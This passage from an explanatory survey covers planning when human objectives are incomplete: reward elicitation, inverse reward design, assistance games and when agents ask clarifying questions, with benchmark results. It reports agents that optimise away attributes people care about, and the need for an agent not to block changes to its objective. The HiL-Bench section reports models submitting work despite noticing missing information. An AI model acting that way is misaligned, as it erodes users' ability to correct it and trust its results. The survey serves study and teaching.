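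People have blind spots too. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, simulated a driving agent that had never encountered ambulances and a human driver who handled trucks badly. The agent used the human's demonstrations to work out which features it had ignored but the human paid attention to. It also compared its own choices with those it predicted the human would make, and used the differences to estimate where each of them was likely to fail. Control then went to whichever driver was less likely to be in a blind spot. The pair did much better than either driver alone, and almost as well as they would have under the best possible rule for sharing control.

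The method depended on picking out the relevant features. The trees were green in training and red in the "real" world, a difference that didn't matter for driving. Without feature selection, the system treated the red trees as a sign of danger everywhere and always handed control to the human. The method also assumes that the agent and the human never share a blind spot. A program again simulated the human, so neither study measured how well real people notice what an agent has missed.

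### How people weigh risks

Even when people know the probability of a danger, they may not choose the plan with the highest expected return. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow traffic light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a late-return fee. The chance of a red light was either 95% or 5%. Some questions stated the chance, some described what had happened to earlier drivers, and some gave no figure. Most people chose to stop in every version, although accelerating had the higher expected payoff when the chance of a red light was 5%.

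In a second study, 50 people said which of two towers of cups they would build with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. According to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab, 84% of choices in preliminary studies were for the stable tower. Choosing it gives up only one point per tower on average. In the driving study, people made the better choice in 93% of trials where one option was clearly superior. The bias therefore seems to affect choices mostly when the options are close in average value, which is also when people lose the fewest points by it.

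Kwon and colleagues compared two models of these choices. In the "noisy rational" model, people make random mistakes, but the option with the higher expected reward is never less likely to be chosen than the other. This model cannot explain why most people would prefer the worse option. The second is cumulative prospect theory, from behavioural economics, which transforms both payoffs and probabilities. For gains, a payoff R counts as R^α, and a probability p counts as

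w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When α and γ are below 1, large gains count for less than their face value, while small probabilities count for more than their actual size and large probabilities count for less. The formulas for losses are similar but include an extra factor that can make losses count for more than equal gains.

This could greatly change the break-even probability in the valley. With the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 (α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61), a person treats a 90% chance of clear weather as if it were only 71%. Someone who weighed the routes this way would avoid the valley whenever the chance of fog was above about 5%, even though avoiding it gives a higher average score only when that chance is above 22%. If fog came on 10% of days, they would lose an average of 11 points a day.

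But a planner can't correct for this with a standard formula. The same values predict that people will prefer the unstable tower, because its 20% chance of standing counts as 26%, yet most people preferred the stable one. Kwon and colleagues therefore fitted the model's parameters to their participants' choices. The fitted model matched those choices much better than the noisy rational model did, but it also had more parameters to adjust.

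Stronger evidence comes from a laboratory test in which ten people built towers with a real robot arm. The participants chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used prospect theory to predict which cup they would take, it got in their way less often and the teams finished sooner. So prospect theory can help a robot work around people's choices, but the study didn't test whether it can help a planner interpret their advice.

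The driving study suggests that giving people better numbers wouldn't remove the problem, since most participants stopped even when they knew the chance of a red light was 5%. A planner told to "avoid the valley" can't separate the dispatcher's caution from the facts. But if the dispatcher says "fog comes about one day in ten", the planner can compare this with the 22% break-even probability and take the short route.

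## Knowing only part of what matters

A dispatcher can compare a fog rate with the 22% break-even point only because the payoffs of both routes are known. In many tasks, nobody can list all the payoffs. A person may be able to state some of them, or say only which of two outcomes is better, and this information can make the plan worse even when it is true.

Suppose a drone can fly ten hours a week over a harbour, a coast and a forest. Its owner values a schedule at

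√h + √c + √f,

where h, c and f are the hours over each area. The square roots mean that the first hour over an area is worth more than the fifth. The drone now spends three hours over each area and has one hour to spare. The owner asks an agent to improve the schedule but mentions only the harbour and the coast, so the agent maximises √h + √c.

| Schedule | Harbour | Coast | Forest | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
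| Current | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| Agent told only about the harbour and the coast | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Agent also told not to reduce anything unmentioned | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 5.474 |
| Best possible | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.477 |

The owner said nothing false, but the value fell by 0.72 because the agent's objective gives no weight to forest hours. If the owner also tells the agent not to reduce anything the owner hasn't mentioned, the value rises by 0.28 instead. That gain is 99% of the difference in value between the current schedule and the best one, even though the agent still doesn't know that the forest matters.

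Omissions like this are hard to avoid. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who draft contracts, since both struggle to turn everything they intend into terms others can carry out.

### When an incomplete objective lowers the value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such a loss is certain. Their model rests on these assumptions:

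- The person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- The agent's objective mentions only some of the attributes, and more of any of those raises its score.
- The agent keeps changing the world until its score is as high as it can go.
- Each attribute has a minimum, which may be very low.

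If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the agent's objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it further and use the freed resources for something in its objective.

The main theorem adds a condition on the person's values, which is roughly that any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. This typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. Under this condition, the world's value to the person eventually falls below any level u, however low, if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

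The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the agent's objective among all states worth at least u to the person. From there, the agent can still raise its score by reducing an unmentioned attribute and increasing a mentioned one. The agent's best state is therefore worth less than u to the person. This holds for any choice of attributes to mention and any method of optimisation.

The loss in the drone example depends on three assumptions. If a contract guarantees the forest two hours, the agent chooses 4, 4 and 2, which is worth 5.41 and beats the current schedule. The incomplete objective lowers the value only if the guaranteed minimum is below about 50 minutes. If every hour over any area is worth the same, moving from 3, 3 and 3 to 5, 5 and 0 raises the value from 9 to 10, because the drone uses its spare hour and the hours taken from the forest are worth just as much elsewhere.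 If the forest has its own drone, which cannot fly elsewhere, the agent has no reason to change that drone's hours.

The result also depends on how far the agent goes, and an agent with the same objective would have done some good if it had stopped early. Using the spare hour raises the value to 5.474. Taking time from the forest then lowers the value, but the schedule becomes worse than the current one only after the forest has lost more than two of its three hours.

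Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same rise and fall in a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the objective. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If the system maximises revenue plus engagement, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. That outcome is worth 14.1 in total, while an equal split would be worth 20. The loss is limited here because negative amounts, once squared, also use up resources.

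Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach similar conclusions about powerful agents in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, a coding agent that made random changes to an energy grid's software would be unlikely to get one accepted, let alone cause serious harm. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid the catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

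*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that however small the margin of error allowed in an objective, some objective within that margin is catastrophic. But the proof uses an unnatural objective, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce anything like it.

### Limiting changes and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a remedy in which the agent holds every attribute its objective omits at its current level. If the objective values the other attributes correctly while these are held fixed, any rise in the agent's score is an equal rise in value. The drone reached 5.474 this way. But the agent has to know what it must not change. The schedule includes forest hours, but the planning model may leave out the noise over a nearby village entirely.

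Another remedy is to update the objective regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is the person's value, C measures the use of resources and sᵢ is the amount of the attribute. It is the value gained per unit of resource spent on that attribute. For the drone it is 1/(2√hours), so it is highest for the area with the fewest hours. The person should mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity and change the list when others overtake them.

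Suppose the schedule were 2 hours for the harbour, 2 for the coast and 6 for the forest, worth 5.28. An agent told only about the harbour and the coast would move time to them from the forest, which would improve the schedule until each area had 3.33 hours, the best possible split. If nobody intervened, the agent would continue until the hours were 5, 5 and 0. The owner can prevent this without knowing the formula, as long as they know which two areas are most neglected and notice when that stops being true.

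This remedy also depends on how the agent behaves. An agent could take a large amount from an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. If the person must allow for this, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent wastes nothing. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react and must not prevent the person from changing the objective.

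Combining the two remedies works best. The person mentions only the most and the least sensitive attributes, the agent holds everything else constant, and the person then updates the pair. Starting from 3.5 hours for the harbour, 3.5 for the coast and 3 for the forest, the agent first divides the harbour's and the forest's hours equally, giving each 3.25. It next does the same for the coast and one of the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in their model this process converges to the best possible state, assuming that each further unit of an attribute adds no more value and takes no fewer resources than the one before. The person has to compare attributes at every update but describes only two at a time.

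### Keeping every payoff that fits

The agent in the drone example treated an unmentioned payoff as zero, but it could instead treat the payoff as unknown. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012), the agent keeps a reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with what the person has said.

An order among the areas is enough to define such a set. Suppose the owner says that the harbour and the coast matter equally and the forest matters no more than either. The value of a schedule is then √h + √c + w√f, where w is somewhere between 0 and 1. The two rules from the fog example now give very different schedules:

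| Rule | Hours (harbour, coast, forest) | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 1.01 |
| Minimax regret | About 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 | 0.23 |

Every schedule has its lowest value when the forest is worthless. The worst-case rule optimizes for that case and so gives the forest no time, although the same rule was the cautious one in the fog example. Minimax regret, which picks the plan whose largest possible shortfall from the best plan is smallest, gives the forest an hour in case it matters. If w is 1, this schedule is slightly better than the current one.

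Regan and Boutilier apply minimax regret to plans with many steps. They describe a policy by a list f of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. If r lists the corresponding rewards, the policy's expected return is r · f, the sum of each reward times its frequency. The agent chooses the f that minimises

max over r in the reward set, and over policies g, of (r · g − r · f).

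The calculation alternates between two problems. The planner finds the best policy against a short list of possible rewards and rival policies. A second program then searches for the reward function and rival policy that would make this policy look worst, and adds them to the list. When the search finds nothing worse than what is already on the list, the policy is optimal by this rule. The planner cannot work backwards one step at a time, because that would allow the unknown rewards to change from step to step.

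In tests on random tasks with 50 unknown rewards, the planner started with a range for each reward. It asked whether a reward was above a certain number, and a program that knew the true rewards answered yes or no. The planner needed fewer than 100 answers on average to find a policy it could prove optimal. The ranges still had 68% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty about rewards did not affect the choice of policy. In a task about dividing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the 900 rewards.

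These guarantees require every answer to be true. One wrong answer can remove the true reward function from the set, and the planner may then assign high confidence to a bad policy. The exact calculation is practical only for small tasks, though an approximation kept the average error in regret well under 10%.

### Outcomes that nobody has ranked

Sometimes a person can't say which of two outcomes is better, even roughly. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, show how to plan without forcing an answer. Their example is a robot bee that pollinates Bob's garden. Tulips have the shortest lives, so Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

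- A: the robot pollinates tulips first, then at least one other kind of flower.
- B: it pollinates two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids.
- C: it pollinates only tulips.
- D: it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

Bob likes A best and D least, but he has no view on whether B is better than C. Each outcome depends on the order of events, so the researchers write each one as a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula for finite sequences. They combine the formulas into one automaton, whose states also record Bob's ranking, and then search the product of this automaton and the planning model.

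Rain, a roaming bird and a battery that lasts only 12 steps mean that no policy is certain to achieve A. The planner therefore has to compare policies by the probabilities they give to all four outcomes. In one of the three methods in the paper, a policy beats another if it does at least as well on each of these probabilities and better on at least one:

- the probability of A;
- the probability of A or B;
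- the probability of A or C.

Each line contains an outcome together with everything Bob prefers to it. The planner discards a policy if any other policy beats it. Two of the policies that remained were very different:

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly daisies or orchids first | 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Mostly tulips | 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 0.9% |

The tulip policy has the higher chance of A, but the other policy has a much higher chance of A or B. Bob's ranking doesn't determine which to choose, so someone has to assign weights to the three probabilities. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the outcome they usually lead to can change even when Bob's preferences don't. They led to outcome C 70% of the time when the robot moved reliably, and to outcome B 82% of the time when it reached its target cell only 70% of the time. Bob might find it easier to choose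 between the two policies after seeing their probabilities than to set weights in advance.

The method assumes that Bob's ranking is consistent and that he has mentioned everything he cares about. It treats two sequences as equally good if the best outcomes they satisfy are the same, so damage to a vegetable bed he hadn't mentioned would not affect the robot's choice.

### A stated objective as evidence

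People usually write an objective with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses those situations to infer what the objective leaves unspecified. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt but doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava. A robot that follows her objective literally may drive into the lava.

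The proposed robot treats the objective only as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that she probably chose an objective that leads to good results in the situations she considered:

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the expected true return that a robot earns by following the stated objective in those situations. A higher β means the designer is better at choosing objectives. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible true objective is.

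The training situations contained no lava, so an objective that penalises lava explains the designer's choice just as well as one that ignores it. Her stated objective is therefore strong evidence about grass, which she did consider, but no evidence that lava is safe.

The same reasoning can help the drone. Suppose the owner wrote the objective √h + √c when the forest's three hours were fixed. That objective would have led to the best schedule whether or not the forest mattered, so the agent should treat w as unknown when it later becomes able to move the forest's hours.

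The agent still needs a rule for acting under this uncertainty. Maximising the average return is the same as planning with the average reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst case instead. The last table showed a problem with the worst-case rule, which they avoid by measuring every possible reward function relative to a reference point, such as the starting state.

Suppose the drone's agent measures gains and losses from the current schedule. Taking an hour from the forest is then bad if w is 1, and giving the forest an extra hour wastes that hour if w is 0. The schedule with the best worst case is 3.5, 3.5 and 3 hours. The agent chose the same schedule when the owner told it not to reduce anything unmentioned, but now it doesn't need that instruction.

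In the experiments, robots crossed grids in which 5% of the squares were lava, although the designer had considered only grids of dirt and grass. The method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate input for each type of ground. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The method still worked when the reward depended directly on those measurements, but it did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on those labels. The robot then had to find a reward function of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the labels, which is harder than matching behaviour planned from the measurements.

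The researchers generated the designer's objectives themselves, so the tests don't show what real designers forget. The method also assumes that designers make random mistakes, while people may make the same mistake repeatedly. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

A designer can reduce the uncertainty by considering more situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments and treats each function as evidence about the same true objective. This was less work for the designers and led to better performance.

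### Assistance games

In inverse reward design, the person states an objective once and the robot then works alone. In an assistance game, the two act together and the agent keeps learning from what the person does. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit the idea to two earlier papers. Fern and colleagues (2014) called such problems "hidden-goal MDPs", and a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and others called them "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A game proceeds as follows:

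1. Chance determines the starting state and the goal θ. The person knows θ, but the assistant knows only how likely each possible goal is.
2. At each step t, the person takes an action aᴴ and the assistant an action aᴿ.
3. Both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the state changes.
4. The assistant chooses its next action using the history of states and actions, but it never sees θ.

The aim is to find behaviour for both players that maximises

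E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)].

Suppose the drone's assistant proposes 5, 5 and 0 hours, and the owner moves an hour back to the forest. In an assistance game, this change is evidence that the forest matters, so the assistant may move a second hour there itself. An agent with a fixed objective would treat the change as interference. The assistant also has no reason to deceive the owner, because its reward depends on the true goal rather than the owner's approval.

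To learn from the owner's actions, the assistant needs a model of how people with different goals behave. If the model is wrong, the assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct action. The standard game also assumes that the person knows the goal completely and only has to convey it, which is false if the owner isn't sure how much the forest matters.

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It is set in a version of the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant has to work out what to build by watching the person.

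A standard learning method barely helped, because it had to use one noisy reward to learn both to predict the house and to choose useful actions. AssistanceZero separates these tasks: a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a search program uses those predictions to plan. It trained with a simulated person, modelled on 18 recorded building sessions by five people. In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only 3% and reduced the person's actions by about four.

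Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed others like them. But participants could see the plan of the house on their screens throughout, so the study tested help for people who knew exactly what they wanted.

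Laidlaw and colleagues left language models to future work, and others have since begun adapting the framework to them. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) represents what the user wants as a list of possible goals in ordinary language, each with a probability. The list can grow, shrink and change during a conversation, so the designer doesn't have to write down every possible goal in advance. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats messages as moves in the game. It tests assistants on simulated users and gives each assistant an imperfect model of the user, since no assistant will have a perfect model of a real person.

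Solving these games exactly is still too hard in general. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games with an exact and practical solution, and test the solution on a simple block-building task. In these games, the person can reveal the goal in a single step by choosing among actions that would be equally good for the task. The robot has to recognise that the person chose the action to inform it, because a robot that assumes the person is only trying to do the task cannot tell the goals apart.

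*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies games that repeat many times with changing goals, and gives the first efficient algorithms for them with a performance guarantee. Over many rounds, the average reward of the human and the agent approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

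The 63% is guaranteed even in the hardest cases, and a pair may do much better in an ordinary task. But the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too. The algorithm repeatedly calculates good policies for both players from all the goals so far, and the person then acts on the policy calculated for them. An owner who just moves an hour back to the forest when the schedule looks wrong would not have this guarantee.

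## When an agent should ask, and what the answers add

The drone's owner corrected the schedule only after noticing that it looked wrong. An agent can also ask before it acts, which may prevent a mistake but takes the person's time. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how the answer would change what the agent does, and on whether the answer would come in time for the agent to use it.

### Answers that come too late

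In the valley example, a perfect weather report before departure adds 12 points for an agent that knows fog comes on 40% of days. Suppose instead that the agent sets off on the long route and phones the observer from the road, when turning back would lose it 10 points. It turns back on clear days, earning 80 points instead of 70, and carries on in fog, so the call adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. If turning back loses it 20 points or more, the call adds nothing, even though the observer is as reliable as before.

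*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in AI agents whose tasks take hundreds of steps. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through, with the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts falling from 78% to about the level without clarification. Information about a task's inputs remained useful until about halfway. After that, asking about anything led to worse results than never asking.

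An ideal planner could ignore a late answer and lose only the time and effort spent asking. The agents must therefore have used late answers badly or lost too much by asking.

### The value of a question

The value of a question is the value of the information in its answer minus the penalty for asking. The agent should ask a question if its value is above zero. If several questions qualify, it should start with the most valuable.

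A common alternative is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty the most, which can lead the agent to ask quite different questions. Researchers usually measure uncertainty as entropy, Σ p log₂(1/p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 2 bits for four equally likely possibilities.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the bridge on the long route is unsafe, and that crossing an unsafe bridge loses 500 points. The long route's expected return is then 41.5, so the agent takes the short route, worth 54, unless it learns more. One of four equally likely clerks will sign for the parcel, but which clerk signs doesn't affect the return. The agent loses 5 points for each question it asks.

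| Question | Uncertainty removed | Expected return after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which clerk will sign? | 2 bits | 54 | −5 |
| Is there fog in the valley? | 0.97 bits | 70.6 | 11.6 |
| Is the bridge safe? | 0.29 bits | 69.2 | 10.2 |

An agent that chooses questions to reduce uncertainty asks about the clerk, which wastes 5 points. The bridge question removes less than a third as much uncertainty as the fog question but is worth nearly as much, because the answer lets the agent take the long route without risking a very large loss.

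In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) take a similar view of incomplete instructions. They remove details from the instructions for long tasks, then run agents on the altered instructions to see which omissions matter. Some are critical to the outcome, but others are harmless, and asking about those interrupts someone for no benefit.

An agent that values questions one at a time can miss facts that are useful only together. In the earlier example of a coloured lamp and a secret code, the two facts together revealed whether there was fog, but either alone was worthless, so the agent would ask about neither.

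### Asking when the planner cannot choose

Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, built an early system that decided for itself when to ask. Its planner breaks a large task into smaller ones, as a builder might divide "build a house" into the foundation, walls and roof. There are often several ways to divide a task, called methods, and the planner handles the choice as follows:

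1. It simulates a few steps with each method and notes how long the plan becomes and how many goals remain.
2. It scores each method on these results and on how many of the expert's earlier preferences favour or oppose it.
3. It converts the scores into probabilities and calculates their entropy.
4. If the entropy is above 0.5, it asks the expert. With natural logarithms and two methods, this means that neither has a probability above about 80%.

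The expert answers with a rule that the planner can reuse, such as "if there is space on the table, put the block there instead of stacking it."

The researchers tested the system on 12 types of planning problem, with 10 minutes of computation per problem. It solved more problems and found shorter plans than the same planner with no advice, with advice given in advance, or with questions asked at random moments. Preferences the planner had asked for changed its decision 87% of the times they applied, compared with 77% for preferences the expert had given in advance. People giving advice in advance had to guess which situations the planner would reach. This was easier in familiar puzzles like the Towers of Hanoi, where advice given in advance led to plans about as short as those the system found by asking. The researchers played the expert themselves, so the study doesn't show how well anyone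 else would have answered.

High entropy shows that the planner can't choose between methods, but the methods may be equally good, in which case asking about them is pointless. Overconfidence is a more serious problem, since a planner whose model contains no fog has no reason to ask about the valley.

### Simulating the answers first

The REVOIR system, described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, uses a language model to estimate what a question is worth. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot for an omelette but doesn't mention which milk to use. The system would work as follows:

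1. It lists several things the user might want, in ordinary language, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
2. It writes several questions it could ask.
3. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer if each item on the list were true.
4. After each predicted answer, it updates the weights, works out what it would then do, and estimates how well that would satisfy the user.
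5. It averages these estimates and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing an answer.
6. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of acting immediately.

The comparison changes if the user can correct the robot afterwards. Suppose the robot thinks the user is 70% likely to want dairy milk and 30% likely to want oat milk. The right choice earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and asking takes away 1 point. If the robot has only one chance, acting immediately is worth 7 points on average and asking is worth 9, so it should ask. If the user can send the omelette back and lose only 2 points, acting immediately is worth 7 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4, so the robot should start cooking. If a correction takes away 5 points, acting immediately is worth only 8.5, so the robot should ask. In this example, asking is better whenever a correction takes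 away more than about 3.3 points.

An answer is useful only if the agent can then find a better action, and language models don't always find the best one. The paper gives a condition under which asking still helps. Suppose all actions have values within a range of width D, and each action the model proposes after an answer has at least a 1 − δ chance of being within ε of the best. If the agent proposes K actions and takes the best of them, its average shortfall is at most

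ε + (D − ε)δᴷ.

Asking improves the result if an ideal agent would gain more from the answer than this limit. With D = 100, ε = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 51 points for one proposal and about 5 for five proposals. An agent that considers several actions after each answer can therefore benefit from questions that would be too risky for an agent that takes its first idea.

The researchers first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with one language model playing the user and another grading the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, an agent that answered immediately scored 0.495, and one that could see the correct answer and rephrase it scored 0.619. REVOIR scored 0.553 after an average of 5.6 questions, closing 47% of the gap between those two scores. A version that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked as many as 9.1 questions but never scored above 0.540. A different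 method generated 20 responses and took a majority vote on whether to ask. It scored 0.564, but such methods used up to two to four times as much text.

When the user could correct an answer, REVOIR asked less. It scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections, while the version that aimed to reduce uncertainty scored 0.58 with 6.9.

The other test was closer to planning. An agent had to carry out cooking tasks in a simulated house with over 230 objects while satisfying preferences that the user hadn't mentioned, such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users whose preferences it had seen examples of, and 56.0% for users it had never encountered. An agent that the test's creators had trained to ask for clarification satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored about 6 points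 lower than REVOIR.

Much of REVOIR's lead came from the examples. Without them, it satisfied 51.5% of one group's preferences and 49.5% of the other's. This was about as good as always asking, but REVOIR asked only one eleventh as many questions.

The user in the household test was also a simulation. In the factual test, people agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This is some evidence that the simulated user could recognise a good answer, but real people might word their replies less clearly or not know what they want.

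### Asking only what separates the actions

*MINT* (Fang, Imani and Lan, 2026) uses a tree of yes/no questions. In one test, an agent crossing a grid meets an object it doesn't recognise, which might block its way or bring a reward or a penalty. Each branch rules out some of these possibilities, and a neural network estimates the value of every action on that branch and how uncertain that value is. The agent stops dividing a branch once one action is clearly best. A language model then merges branches that lead to the same action and turns the remaining differences into questions, so the agent shouldn't ask about anything that wouldn't affect its choice.

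In a modified Pacman game, two agents that could not ask questions scored 271 and 325. An agent that asked for the right action whenever it was uncertain scored 422 and asked 27 times on average. MINT scored 435 with about seven questions, which were answered by a language model with full knowledge of the game. The 13-point difference between the two agents that asked is smaller than the usual variation in the results, so MINT's main benefit was needing fewer answers.

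### Agents that don't notice what is missing

All these methods rely on the agent's own estimate of how well it would do without help. Suppose success earns 100 points, a helper succeeds 90% of the time, and asking deducts 10 points. The agent should ask if its own chance of success is below 80%. If that chance is 50% but the agent estimates it at 95%, it won't ask and will earn 30 fewer points on average than if it had. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a small language model that can pass its task to a stronger one, and derives a limit on the small model's losses that depends on calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches its actual success rate.

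Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, test whether agents notice what they need to ask. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 tasks that involve writing a database query, and created three to five problems in each:

- 42% were missing facts. For example, one task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick".
- 36% were ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently.
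- 22% were contradictions. One task asked about schools in northern California but named schools in the south.

An agent can send questions to a language model that simulates a human. If a question concerns one of the planted problems, the agent receives the exact answer. Otherwise, it learns only that the question was irrelevant. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could rarely solve without asking but could usually solve when given all the answers at the start.

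The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts. "Share recovered" is the success rate when the agent had to ask divided by the success rate when it had all the information.

| Model | All information | Agent must ask | Share recovered | Problems it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
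| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 6% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 20% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 40% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 43% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| **Programming** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 2% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
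| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 14% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models usually went ahead on a wrong assumption without noticing that anything was missing. Gemini asked about more of the problems in the database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. Claude often noticed that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the programming tasks were harder because models have learned so many common programming practices that they can always make a plausible guess.

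Success was low partly because an agent had to resolve every problem in a task, and the database tasks had about four each. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each problem would ask about all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to Claude's result. If the chance of asking about each problem rose to 90%, that 36% would rise to 96%. A moderate improvement in asking can therefore greatly increase success on this test, but it would matter less in tasks where one wrong assumption spoils only part of the result.

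Asking everything at the start would not have worked either. In the database tasks, Claude's questions covered 61% of the problems when it could look at the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Early answers are worth more, but an agent often has to do some of the work before it knows what to ask. Waiting is especially risky in research tasks, where a wrong early guess can misdirect every later search. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports on a test by Tencent and Tsinghua University of 211 ambiguous research questions. The best of 11 models answered 43% correctly when it had no hint that the questions might be ambiguous.

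Models can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a bonus for the share of problems it resolved. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks it hadn't trained on. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa.

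Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed scores that appear to be the percentage of all 300 tasks solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3 |
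| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score higher on this list than in the original paper, where they averaged about 24% and 20% over both types of task, so the newer models' scores are best compared with others on the list. The highest scores are about the same as the older models' scores when they had all the information, which averaged 77% to 87%. The list doesn't include the newer models' scores with all the information, so it is unclear how much failing to ask still lowers their scores.

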